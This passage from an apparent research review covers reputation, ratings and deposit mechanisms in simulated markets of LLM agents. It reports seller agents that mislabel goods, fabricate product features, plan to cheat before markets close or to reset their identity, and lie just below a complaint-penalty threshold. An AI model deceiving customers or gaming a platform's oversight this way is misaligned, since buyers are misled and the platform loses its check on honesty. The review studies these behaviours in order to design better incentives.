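Liu and colleagues also paired an agent that saw two past rounds with a copy that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated more in all five models tested. The gap was largest for Llama-4-Scout, where that agent cooperated 32% of the time and its copy 4%. The short-memory agent kept cooperating with a partner that seldom did the same. The comparison doesn't cover earnings, so it can't show how much the agent lost by being forgiving.

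In the three-player public goods game, the researchers describe distrust spreading from a single agent with a long memory to the rest of the group. Their figures support this for two models. Replacing one of three short-memory agents with a long-memory agent cut the group's cooperation from 47% to 28% with GPT-OSS-20B and from 76% to 62% with Mistral-7B. But with Llama-4-Scout, mixed groups cooperated more than groups of only short-memory agents.

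### Training a model to look ahead

To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game. They selected texts that focused on future rounds and long-term benefits, regardless of the choice each text ended with. With 80 visible rounds, the trained model's cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in the public goods game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. The training data included no examples from the last three games.

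The researchers present this as evidence that reasoning about the future protects against the effect of long histories. But 98% of the texts they selected ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever happens. Its results with short histories also suggest this, since training raised cooperation from 38% to 92% in the trust game with only two visible rounds. A long history had hardly affected this model in that game before training, so training did much more than remove that effect.

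Which of the two the model learned matters a lot to an honest partner. An agent that thinks ahead forgives an occasional defection but stops cooperating with a partner who keeps defecting, so it still treats honest partners better than cheats. An agent that always cooperates treats both the same. Liu and colleagues report results only for copies of the trained model playing one another, where both kinds of agent would cooperate nearly all the time. Pairing the trained model with a program that always defects would show which kind it is.

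## Markets in which AI buyers see seller ratings

On a shopping site, a seller's record is usually a rating. A bad rating reduces a dishonest seller's sales only if AI buyers prefer well-rated sellers.

### How strongly ratings sway AI buyers

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shopping site and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each pick one of eight products on a page. They specified no preferences and told the models to choose something that would suit a typical person. Between trials, they shuffled the products' positions and randomly changed prices, star ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. Because the ratings varied at random, a preference for higher-rated products can't come from some other advantage of those products.

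The table shows the share of purchases a product would get after a single change, starting from 10%. The figures for ratings and badges come from Allouah and colleagues. The others follow from their published estimates, which are based on almost 4,000 choices per model.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
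| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the site | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

An extra tenth of a star in a product's rating increased its share by at least half, far more than a 10% price cut did. The seller could then raise the price by about a quarter with Gemini, a third with Claude and 67% with GPT-4.1 before losing the advantage. But for Claude, being in the top row was worth as much as a quarter of a star, so a worse-rated product could easily outsell a better-rated one further down the page.

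When two listings were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated one in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. The older GPT-4o failed in 71.7%.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on a simpler choice between two similar products, each open in its own browser tab. The ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100 and the prices by at most 50%. Thirty people chose between the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points more often five of the models chose a product when it had the advantage named in the column.

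| Buyer | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Seen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 75 | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 | −9 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 32 | 53 | −10 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 1 | 89 |
| People | 5 | 9 | not tested | 4 |

For 14 of the 17 models, the effect of a higher rating was between 34 and 81 points. Most models responded much more to price when the ratings were equal, as if they compared ratings first and used price to break a tie. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the product it saw first. The three effects on people were small, and none was statistically significant.

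Cherep and colleagues took the ratings from the shop's catalogue instead of assigning them at random, so the better-rated products may also have been more appealing in other ways. The randomised results of Allouah and colleagues make it unlikely that such differences explain the whole effect. Human shoppers seem to react less to ratings than AI agents do. Cherep and colleagues cite a field experiment on the furniture site Wayfair in which an extra half star raised sales by about 5%, though they warn that the settings are too different for a direct comparison.

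Larger differences in rating did not have much larger effects, which suggests that the models respond mostly to which product has the higher rating, not to the size of the difference. If so, a seller rated just above its rivals gets nearly all the benefit of a good record, and it would lose little by lying unless the resulting bad rating put it behind a competitor.

The AI buyer's preference for high ratings also depends on what its user wants. When the buyer was told that the user "doesn't put much stock in what other customers think", ratings influenced its choices much less and price somewhat more. Telling the buyer that the user valued highly rated products had the opposite effect.

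In both experiments, the ratings were for products rather than sellers. A cheap item may have a low rating because its quality is poor, even if its seller described it accurately. The results show that AI buyers respond to ratings, but testing whether they reward honesty also requires sellers who can lie.

### What a lie earns and what it can cost

Lei and colleagues' market, TruthMarketTwin, includes such sellers. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. A high-quality product costs the seller $4 to produce and is worth $12 to the buyer, while a low-quality product costs $2 and is worth $4. The platform fixes the price at $8 for anything advertised as high quality and $3 for anything advertised as low quality.

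| What the seller does | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high quality | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high quality | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells high quality as low quality | −$1 | $9 |

A deception earns $2 more than an honest high-quality sale, and losing one honest sale costs $4. In the break-even condition, the cost of honesty c is therefore 2 and the benefit b is 4, so a lie is unprofitable if it loses the seller more than half an honest sale in later rounds.

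AI buyers might well react that strongly. A one-star review added to 39 five-star reviews lowers the average from 5.0 to 4.9. Estimates by Allouah and colleagues imply that a product with 10% of purchases would fall to 6.4% with Claude, 6.1% with Gemini and 4.6% with GPT-4.1. A seller that normally sells at least two items would lose more than $2 if its sales fell by over a third for even one round. After 399 five-star reviews, however, the same bad review lowers the average by only 0.01. The product's share would fall to about 9.5%, or stay at 10% if the site rounds ratings to one decimal place.

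Sellers have a stronger reason to cheat over a whole round than in the single-item comparison of one lost sale with two deceptions. Each seller can spend $18 per round on production, enough for nine low-quality items, which earn $54 if they all pass as high quality. An honest seller earns at most $17, by making four high-quality items and one low-quality item.

Suppose that buyers refuse all high-quality claims from a seller as soon as its bad ratings appear, but still buy its honestly labelled low-quality goods, which are worth their price whoever sells them. A seller that cheats for one round and then sells nine honestly labelled low-quality items in each of the remaining nine rounds earns $54 + $81 = $135, less than the $170 it would earn from ten honest rounds. If it can cheat for two rounds before the ratings appear, it earns $108 + $72 = $180. A two-round delay is therefore enough to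 make cheating more profitable than honesty, even if every buyer reacts this harshly once the ratings are visible.

### Ratings that cost no sales

Buyers in TruthMarketTwin did not penalize sellers for bad ratings, so the reward gap was effectively zero. They bought every listed item in every version of the experiment, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. A bad rating could not lower the price either, because the platform set prices.

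The design made this result likely, because the ten buyers could together spend $600 per round, while the goods on sale in the ratings-only market cost about $240. They had enough money to buy from honest and dishonest sellers alike. About 82% of the items advertised as high quality really were, so buying one gained the buyer $2.60 on average. Only sellers that lied more than half the time were worth avoiding. The result therefore can't show how GPT-4o would use ratings if it had to pick one seller, although its poor performance with 0.1-star differences suggests it might use them poorly.

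Lei and colleagues gave buyers large budgets so that changes in the market would come only from the sellers. They show that, with demand this high, sellers that care only about profit should mislabel everything from the first round. The GPT-4o sellers mislabeled goods in only 45.8 of 357 sales per run, or 13%. They had been told that a higher rating might attract more buyers and that buyers might not purchase everything, and their written reasoning often included plans to rebuild trust after bad ratings. They may have stayed mostly honest to protect sales that were never at risk, or GPT-4o may be inclined to label goods correctly. A market without ratings would have helped to separate these explanations, but both markets in the experiment had ratings.

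The amount of cheating is also uncertain. For a market with only ratings, Lei and colleagues report 131.6 mislabelled items per run (26% of listings) in their results on the sellers' plans, nearly three times as many as in their main comparison.

### Adding a deposit

In a second version of the market, a seller can back its claim with a deposit, which Lei and colleagues call a warrant. The deposit is $8 for a claim of high quality and $2 for a claim of low quality. A buyer who receives something worse than advertised can pay $1 to challenge the claim and receive the deposit. A seller caught selling low quality as high loses $2 on the sale instead of earning $6, and the deceived buyer gains $3 instead of losing $4.

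If buyers challenge a fraction p of false claims, a seller earns an average of 6 − 8p per false claim. Honesty earns more once p exceeds one quarter. Buyers have good reason to challenge every false claim, because they already know the item is bad and stand to gain $7. Unlike a bad rating, the penalty comes in the same round and doesn't depend on what later buyers do. It is just as large in the last round, and a seller can't avoid it by changing its name.

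The table gives averages over five runs of each market.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Misrepresented sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Total buyer utility | $776 | $1,485 |

Misrepresented sales fell by more than two-thirds, but this accounts for only $127 of the buyers' $709 gain. Nearly all the rest came from the additional high-quality goods. Sellers spent 64% of their production budgets with ratings alone and 92% with deposits. Some of the money may have gone unspent because some sellers used a round to reset their identity instead of listing anything.

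It is also unclear how the deposits reduced cheating. The reported profits match the payoffs exactly if sellers earned the full $6 on all 14 misrepresented sales, so either no seller forfeited a deposit or the totals leave out the penalties. Deposits were voluntary and buyers bought everything, so a seller that planned to lie could skip the deposit and still make the sale. A purely profit-seeking seller would have done this every time. The GPT-4o sellers instead wrote more about accurate advertising, so the rule seems to have changed their behaviour while taking little or no money from them.

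Lei and colleagues then let sellers message one another and opened the conversation with news of a rise in platform fees, a price war or a loan payment due within days.

| Bad news | Misrepresented sales, ratings only | Misrepresented sales, ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment | 9.6 | 1.0 |

With ratings alone, sellers under financial pressure lied far fewer than the 45.8 times in the main comparison, so there was much less cheating for deposits to prevent. These sellers could talk to each other, which may have made them more honest, but the paper is inconsistent about whether sellers in the main comparison could too. In the price war, deposits made almost no difference.

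### Plans to cheat before leaving or to start afresh

In the ratings-only market, Lei and colleagues also questioned every seller in every round about ways to get around a rating system. They kept the questions and answers out of the sellers' memories so that the questioning would not affect later decisions. The figures are averages over five runs with 100 answers each.

| Situation described | Share choosing to exploit it |
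|---|---|
| The market closes after this round | 100% |
| The seller has many bad reviews and can reset its identity | 63.4% |
| The market has just opened and buyers see no history | 43.4% |
| The seller could cut prices to build a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Ratings appear only after a delay | 16.2% |

Theory predicts the 100% for a last round, but there was no mass switch to low quality, even though the sellers could see which round was last. Such a switch would have meant up to 90 low-quality items in the final round. In the main comparison, the whole market sold only 10 to 13 per round from the second round on, not much more than a single seller could produce. The sellers' written reasoning about deception did increase in the last three rounds.

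The wording of the questions probably affected the answers. A new market and a delay in ratings both give sellers time to cheat before buyers find out, yet sellers chose to exploit the new market far more often. The question about the delay offered the option to "act dishonestly", while the question about the new market offered the option to sell low quality for early capital. Sellers were also asked about price cuts, which they could not make because the platform fixed all prices.

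Each seller was asked about a new identity on the premise that it had collected many bad reviews through fraud, whether or not this was true. Sellers also reset their identity in practice, 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. They gained nothing by it, because bad ratings did not reduce their sales. A reset probably also meant a round without income, since their instructions allowed only one action per round. In a market where buyers avoided badly rated sellers, a reset would be worth more and sellers might use it more often.

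### Sellers that customers can recognise

Buyers don't need to rely on public ratings if they can recognise a seller that cheated them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1 in a market that works like car repair. Four buyers each have a big or a small problem, but only the four sellers can tell which. The big repair costs the seller $6 and solves either problem, while the small repair costs $2 and solves only the small one. A solved problem is worth $10 to the buyer. A seller can cheat by doing the small repair on a big problem or by charging the big repair's price for the small one.

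Each market ran for 16 rounds. In one version, the sellers' labels changed every round, so customers could not tell which sellers had treated them badly. In the other, which Erlei and Meub call reputation, sellers kept the same label and each customer saw its own past dealings with them. Customers never saw how a seller had treated anyone else, so this version tests direct reciprocity. The table covers sellers without a stated goal and sellers told to maximise their own earnings, with 15 markets in each column.

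| | No stated goal, changing labels | No stated goal, fixed labels | Own earnings, changing labels | Own earnings, fixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who bought a repair | 77% | 88% | 67% | 78% |
| Big problems given the small repair | 99.8% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Customers' total income | $103 | $184 | $160 | $55 |
| Sellers' total income | $131 | $139 | $84 | $100 |

Fixed labels increased trade by about ten percentage points whether or not sellers had a stated goal. Only sellers without one became more honest about repairs, and they still cheated most customers with big problems. These sellers also planned to overcharge slightly less often across all customers, but the share of actual sales with overcharging rose from 62% to 100%.

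When sellers pursued their own earnings, being able to recognise them left customers much worse off. The four customers together earned $55, but would have earned $102 by never buying anything. Erlei and Meub explain that customers looked mainly at prices and kept returning to cheap sellers regardless of their past behaviour. Customers also had few honest sellers to switch to, so knowing which ones had cheated them was of little use.

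Erlei and Meub compare this with an earlier experiment in which people played the same game. There, fixed labels reduced wrong repairs from 73% to 64% and overcharging from 79% to 62%, while the share of customers who bought rose from 73% to 85%. The effect on people's honesty was also modest, but both kinds of cheating fell.

In another version, customers could verify which repair they had received, so sellers could no longer charge for one they had not done. Fixed labels raised the combined income of customers and sellers from $129 to $242 when sellers had no stated goal, and from $158 to $201 when they were self-interested. But sellers still gave the small repair to at least 97% of big problems. The sellers' instructions affected honesty much more than the labels did. In the original version, sellers told to care about fairness or about everyone's total earnings gave the small repair to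 at most 6% of big problems, with or without fixed labels.

### When the agent behind a name changes

In that experiment, a fixed label always stood for the same model with the same instructions. On a real platform, an agent's operator can replace either one and keep the account's name and rating. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that this is why reputation can't work for language-model agents. An agent combines a model, instructions, tools and memory, and changing any of these can alter how it behaves. They compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, because the score belongs to a name while the character behind it may differ from one deal to the next.

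A small calculation with the prices from TruthMarketTwin shows how much this matters to a buyer. Buying something advertised as high quality is worthwhile there if the claim is true more than half the time. Suppose that a seller's bad record means that it tells the truth 20% of the time, and that a newly configured agent does so 70% of the time. If s is the chance that nothing has changed since the seller earned its record, the buyer should expect the truth with probability

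0.2 × s + 0.7 × (1 − s)

This exceeds one half when s is below 0.4. A buyer who thinks it more than 60% likely that the operator has replaced the agent should therefore buy despite the bad record. Good records also become less predictive of the next sale as a change becomes more likely.

Ratings can give an operator a reason to be honest even if they predict little about how its agent will behave. If buyers avoid a name with bad ratings, the operator loses money whichever model is behind it, and so has an incentive to choose a model and instructions that won't lead to cheating. It then matters less whether a bad rating deters the model itself, which Hu and colleagues doubt. But this works only if buyers react to ratings even though the agent may have changed, and if the operator can't easily start again under a new name.

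Hu and colleagues note that new agent identities cost almost nothing, so an operator can abandon a bad record or create many accounts that praise one another. They conclude that platforms should restrict and monitor agents as they act instead of rating them afterwards. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment. Deposits would solve part of the problem, since the money is at risk in every sale regardless of who or what is behind the name.

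When an agent's model or instructions change, a platform could keep its old ratings visible and mark the date of the change. Buyers could then decide how much weight to give the earlier ratings. Restarting the rating after each change would let a dishonest agent clear its record just by making such a change.

A model update can also change an agent's behaviour without any decision by the operator. In shopping tests by Allouah and colleagues, updating Gemini 2.5 Flash from the preview to the official release switched the model's preference from the bottom row of the page to the top row, and purchases shifted considerably between products. An update could also change how a buyer weighs ratings or how honestly a seller describes its goods.

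### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long Slack marketplace in December 2025 where Claude agents traded real possessions on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend, and the agents negotiated without checking back with them. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for items including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

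Anthropic does not describe any ratings or trading histories that agents could consult. Such records would also have had little effect, because people handed over the goods only after all the deals were done. An agent that had exaggerated the condition of a bicycle would have had no more trades to lose by the time the buyer saw it. The employees did have reputations to protect, though. One told Claude that he was trading with coworkers and that it was "important to be thought of as nice". The project is therefore evidence that agents can trade real goods without a rating system, at least among colleagues, but it provides no evidence about what a rating would add.

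Anthropic's market provides a real case of different models acting under the same name. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which determined who got what. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same seller's agent sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when it ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku. Across all items that sold more than once, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, when the median price was $12.

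The owners hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. These differences concern bargaining rather than honesty, but if people can't tell which model acted for them, strangers who see only a name and a rating are unlikely to do better.

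## A platform penalty for false listings

Ratings can discourage lying only if lies lead to bad ratings. In Lei and colleagues' market, lies always led to bad ratings because every buyer discovered the true quality after paying. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* covers a harder case, in which the platform can't check any claim and sees only how many customers complain. Some misled customers never complain, and some satisfied ones complain by mistake.

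The researchers built their markets from the real catalogues of 3,350 brands. Thirty merchants compete in each market, running on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. A merchant sees its rivals' listings and some of its product's true attributes, then writes its own listing. An attribute it adds counts as fabricated if it is missing from the product's full catalogue record, part of which the merchant can't see. The fabrication rate is the share of added attributes that are fabricated.

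Telling merchants to be honest helped little. Across six wordings of the instruction, merchants under pressure to win fabricated 43% to 93% of what they added, compared with 82% to 99% without it. But the pressure came from other instructions that conflicted with the request for honesty. One told merchants that their "ONLY objective" was to beat competitors on attractiveness, and another ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers". The result shows which of two conflicting instructions the models followed, so it is weaker evidence about how they would treat a request for honesty alone.

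### Buyers who can't detect a lie

The same four models also acted as buyers, choosing between an honest listing and one for the same product with invented features added. Gemma chose the false listing 80% of the time when it had one invented feature and 90% to 99% of the time when it had several. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini chose it at least 95% of the time, and Llama almost always did.

The buyers could hardly have chosen better, because they were instructed to find the best value based on the listed attributes and price, and saw neither the true attributes nor a seller rating. Even a suspicious buyer might choose the longer listing. If three-quarters of added claims are false, a product advertised as waterproof still has a one in four chance of being waterproof, which makes it a better choice than a product at the same price without the claim.

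A listing contains a seller's current claims but doesn't show its past conduct. Until a complaint appears on the record, the only difference buyers can see between an honest seller and a dishonest one is that the dishonest seller's product looks better. Buyers can reward honesty only if earlier customers notice the lie and complain, and the platform shows the result to later buyers.

Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had seller agents write descriptions for real tools that return data from Amazon or Instagram. Buyer agents running on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol chose among ten tools by description alone. Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash copied popular descriptions and falsely claimed that their tools returned certain data. The share of Amazon questions for which buyers picked a tool that could answer fell from 89% to about 30%, close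 to the 28% expected from random choice.

One of these tools, a database of sellers' contact details, could not answer any of the buyers' 360 questions. Buyers chose it up to 53 times per round while the seller described it as a source of product data. The seller twice went back to a more accurate description, and each time nobody chose the tool. Buyers never learned that it had failed earlier customers, because Tang and colleagues deliberately left reputation out of the market.

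An honest seller can't easily stand out by being more specific either. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of tools. The models chose a tool about as often when its description included an added checkable specification as when it included an added superlative such as "world-class". In an earlier exploratory test with five models, adding a star rating made the models choose the tool with sales language less often, by 13 to 42 percentage points, which suggests that a record can compete with a sales pitch.

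Sellers can also imitate a track record. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added single sentences to listings, including "Chosen by over 10,000 customers". They then raised the product's price until buyers chose it only half the time. With each of six of the cues they tested, buyers chose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, and the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Any seller can write a popularity claim, so a platform needs to keep such claims visibly separate from the ratings it calculates itself.

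### Buyers who take the first offer

A better seller can also lose a sale to one that responds faster. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where buyers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, message them and receive offers. The agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some settings. Even GPT-4.1, the model that compared offers most, accepted the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors.

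Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gives a business a 10 to 30 times advantage, and they conclude that speed matters more than quality. However, the businesses in their related test of list order were identical. If they were identical here too, the buyers lost nothing by accepting the first offer, and the agents might have waited if they had reason to expect a better one. The bias is still a problem for an honest seller with a good rating, because the rating can't help once the buyer has paid someone else. A seller that checks its facts before replying could lose to one that immediately tells the buyer what they want to hear.

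This problem is separate from choosing by position in a list. In Bansal and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose businesses about equally often from each position in the search results. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models a choice of hotels and found that five weaker ones picked the first option 88% to 100% of the time, regardless of which hotel it was. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves. Position seems to matter most to capable models when the descriptions give them no other basis for choosing. In *Toolflation*, for example, buyers facing nearly identical descriptions took the first tool 61% to 79% of the time.

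### How complaints lower a reputation

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, each merchant has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which it sees as a rating of up to five stars. Part of any lost reputation comes back each round. The platform then subtracts a penalty, which the researchers call CARP, based on the complaint rate D:

penalty = c × (1 + 3.6r) × max(0, D − 0.075)

Here c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The last factor is zero until more than 7.5% of customers complain. If 20% complain, the excess is 0.125. A seller with a reputation of 0.9 then loses 4.24 × 0.125 × c, or 0.53c, while a seller with a reputation of 0.3 loses 2.08 × 0.125 × c, or 0.26c.

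The trusted seller loses twice as much for the same complaint rate because the researchers assume that customers check its claims less closely, so fewer of them notice a lie. A 20% complaint rate therefore indicates more deception by a trusted seller than by a distrusted one. The figure of 3.6 comes from assuming that a misled customer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. Without the adjustment, the most trusted sellers could lie and receive only a fraction of the usual penalty.

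The adjustment makes up for only part of the difference, because the 7.5% margin stays the same for everyone. Suppose that 5% of customers complain by mistake, and that a false claim makes another 20% complain when the seller has no reputation. The seller loses 0.175c. If its reputation were perfect, the same claim would make only about 4.3% complain, for a total of 9.3%. The penalty would be 4.6 × 0.018 × c, or about 0.085c, which is half as much. (This leaves aside that a trusted seller also reaches more customers.)

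A platform also can't tell from complaints alone how much less closely customers examine a trusted seller's claims. The researchers chose the relationship between trust and scrutiny, and leave measuring it from audits to later work. If customers of trusted sellers complain as readily as other customers, the rule would punish those sellers too harshly.

### Why honest sellers need a margin

In the standard setting, 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake. A flat penalty is proportional to all complaints, so it lowers an honest seller's reputation every round, and a penalty strong enough to deter liars lowers it further. CARP's margin is 1.5 times the rate of mistaken complaints, so an honest seller normally gets no penalty. The table compares the share of its sales that an honest seller kept under each rule.

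| Rule | Honest seller's sales kept |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| CARP | 100% |
| Average of complaints, with recent ones weighted more | 96% |
| Share of satisfied customers over the seller's whole history | 96% |
| Penalty once complaints have built up past a threshold | 96% |
| Flat penalty with c = 3 | 91% |
| CARP without the margin | 89% |

Small sellers might do worse on a real platform. If each customer has a 5% chance of complaining by mistake, an honest seller with 20 customers in a round will get two or more complaints about a quarter of the time. Two complaints are a 10% complaint rate, which is above the margin. A seller with 1,000 customers would almost never exceed the margin by chance. A platform would therefore need a wider margin for small sellers, or would have to wait until they had made enough sales.

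### Merchants that lost sales but kept lying

The researchers compared four versions of the market, called arms, to find out whether the penalty made merchants more honest. Some merchants received a short note when their reputation fell. The neutral note asked the merchant to think about how it organised and worded its listings. The other note, called SPARC, said that reputation and sales had fallen because of something the merchant had changed in its last listing, and ended "Reverse that specific change this round." Merchants in arm B could not lose reputation, so they got the neutral note in the rounds when the matching merchant in arm D got SPARC.

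| Arm | Does lying lower reputation? | Note |
|---|---|---|
| A | no | none |
| B | no | neutral |
| C | yes | neutral |
| D | yes | SPARC |

The neutral note changed fabrication by at most 4 percentage points between arms A and B. The penalty alone also had little effect, as merchants in arm C fabricated about as much as those in arm B. Fabrication was clearly different only in arm D, where a version of SPARC stayed in the merchant's instructions after the first loss. It was 57 and 62 points lower than in arm B for Gemma and Llama, the two heaviest fabricators, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two models.

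The merchants' instructions may explain why losing reputation had so little effect. They said that leaving out any attractive feature a rival offered would lose buyers, but not that false claims lower the rating. A merchant whose sales had fallen could easily conclude that it needed to list more features. The break-even condition determines when honesty is more profitable, but an agent that doesn't connect its losses with its lies may keep lying even then.

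When merchants' instructions explained in every round that false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers, they often wrote that they should correct themselves but still fabricated about half of what they added. With SPARC, the fabrication rate fell to between 6% and 31%.

The researchers conclude that SPARC makes merchants honest out of self-interest, since it contains no mention of honesty and appears only after a loss. But SPARC includes the cause of the loss and instructions for fixing it, so the merchant may just be following instructions. The neutral note doesn't rule this out, because it contains no instruction to remove anything. A better control would be to send SPARC to merchants whose reputation had not fallen, or had fallen after they added a true claim. If they removed the claim just as readily, obedience would explain most of the effect.

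The merchants' written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. In 62% to 80% of their explanations, merchants in the penalty arm blamed a fall in reputation or sales on one of their own claims, and they rarely cited a rule about honesty. But SPARC had just given them a note identifying their own change as the cause. When the note disappeared after reputation recovered, they went back to inventing features until the next loss, so they had not learned a lasting lesson. The longer-lasting version worked by continuing to warn them not to bring the change back.

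### Who supplies the reward

In these markets, the simulator's rules reduce demand when a seller's reputation falls, so the reward gap is part of the design. The four-arm experiment tests how sellers respond to a reward for honesty, not whether AI buyers would provide one. The AI buyers in the test with invented features saw no ratings, and their choices did not determine the merchants' sales.

A simple experiment could link the two halves by having an AI buyer choose between a false listing from a seller with three stars and an honest listing from a seller with four and a half. Allouah and colleagues found that an extra tenth of a star in a product's rating could raise its share of purchases by half or more, so buyers might well prefer the honest seller. But they did not test a better rating against extra features, and nobody seems to have measured how many extra stars it takes to outweigh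 an invented feature.

The answer matters because CARP, unlike the deposits that Lei and colleagues tested, affects a dishonest seller only through later customers.

### Lying just enough to avoid the penalty

A margin for mistaken complaints also allows some lies. The researchers told merchants about the margin and instructed them to keep their complaints just below it. The merchants misjudged how much they could lie, fabricating 47% to 77% of what they added. They lost reputation but still misled 24% to 35% of buyers under CARP. A liar that calculated perfectly would mislead only 2.3%, because it would have to keep its lies small to escape the penalty. A more capable model following the same strategy might therefore do less harm than these did.

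The protection weakens as complaints become less informative. If only 30% of misled customers complain, the perfect liar can mislead 8.8% of buyers. If mistaken complaints rise to 20% and the platform widens its margin to match, the liar can mislead 12.5%. Once misled customers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, the penalty stops working. This is a serious limit for claims such as "organic" or "clinically tested", which customers can rarely check.

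### Newer sellers and untested cases

The four models in this study are well behind current ones, and sellers running on newer models may need less policing. In *Toolflation*, sellers on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ended with at most 0.8 claims per description that contradicted their own evidence, even without a penalty. But Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers ended with 4.7 on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram.

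A request for honesty also worked much better there. In shorter runs on Amazon with Claude Opus 5 as the buyer, one added sentence asking Gemini sellers to describe only what their tool returns cut unsupported claims from 3.9 to 0.8 per description, and buyers' success rose from 41% to 94%. But Tang and colleagues added the sentence to a neutral instruction to win more selections, not to strong commercial pressure, which had raised Gemini's unsupported claims to 5.4 per description when tried alone.

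The CARP paper lists four untested cases: merchants that collude, reputation that follows a seller from one platform to the next, live deployment, and buyers that learn from experience. Collusion could matter a lot because CARP treats every complaint alike. Two merchants could send false complaints about a rival until it passed the margin, and the rival would then lose sales without having lied.
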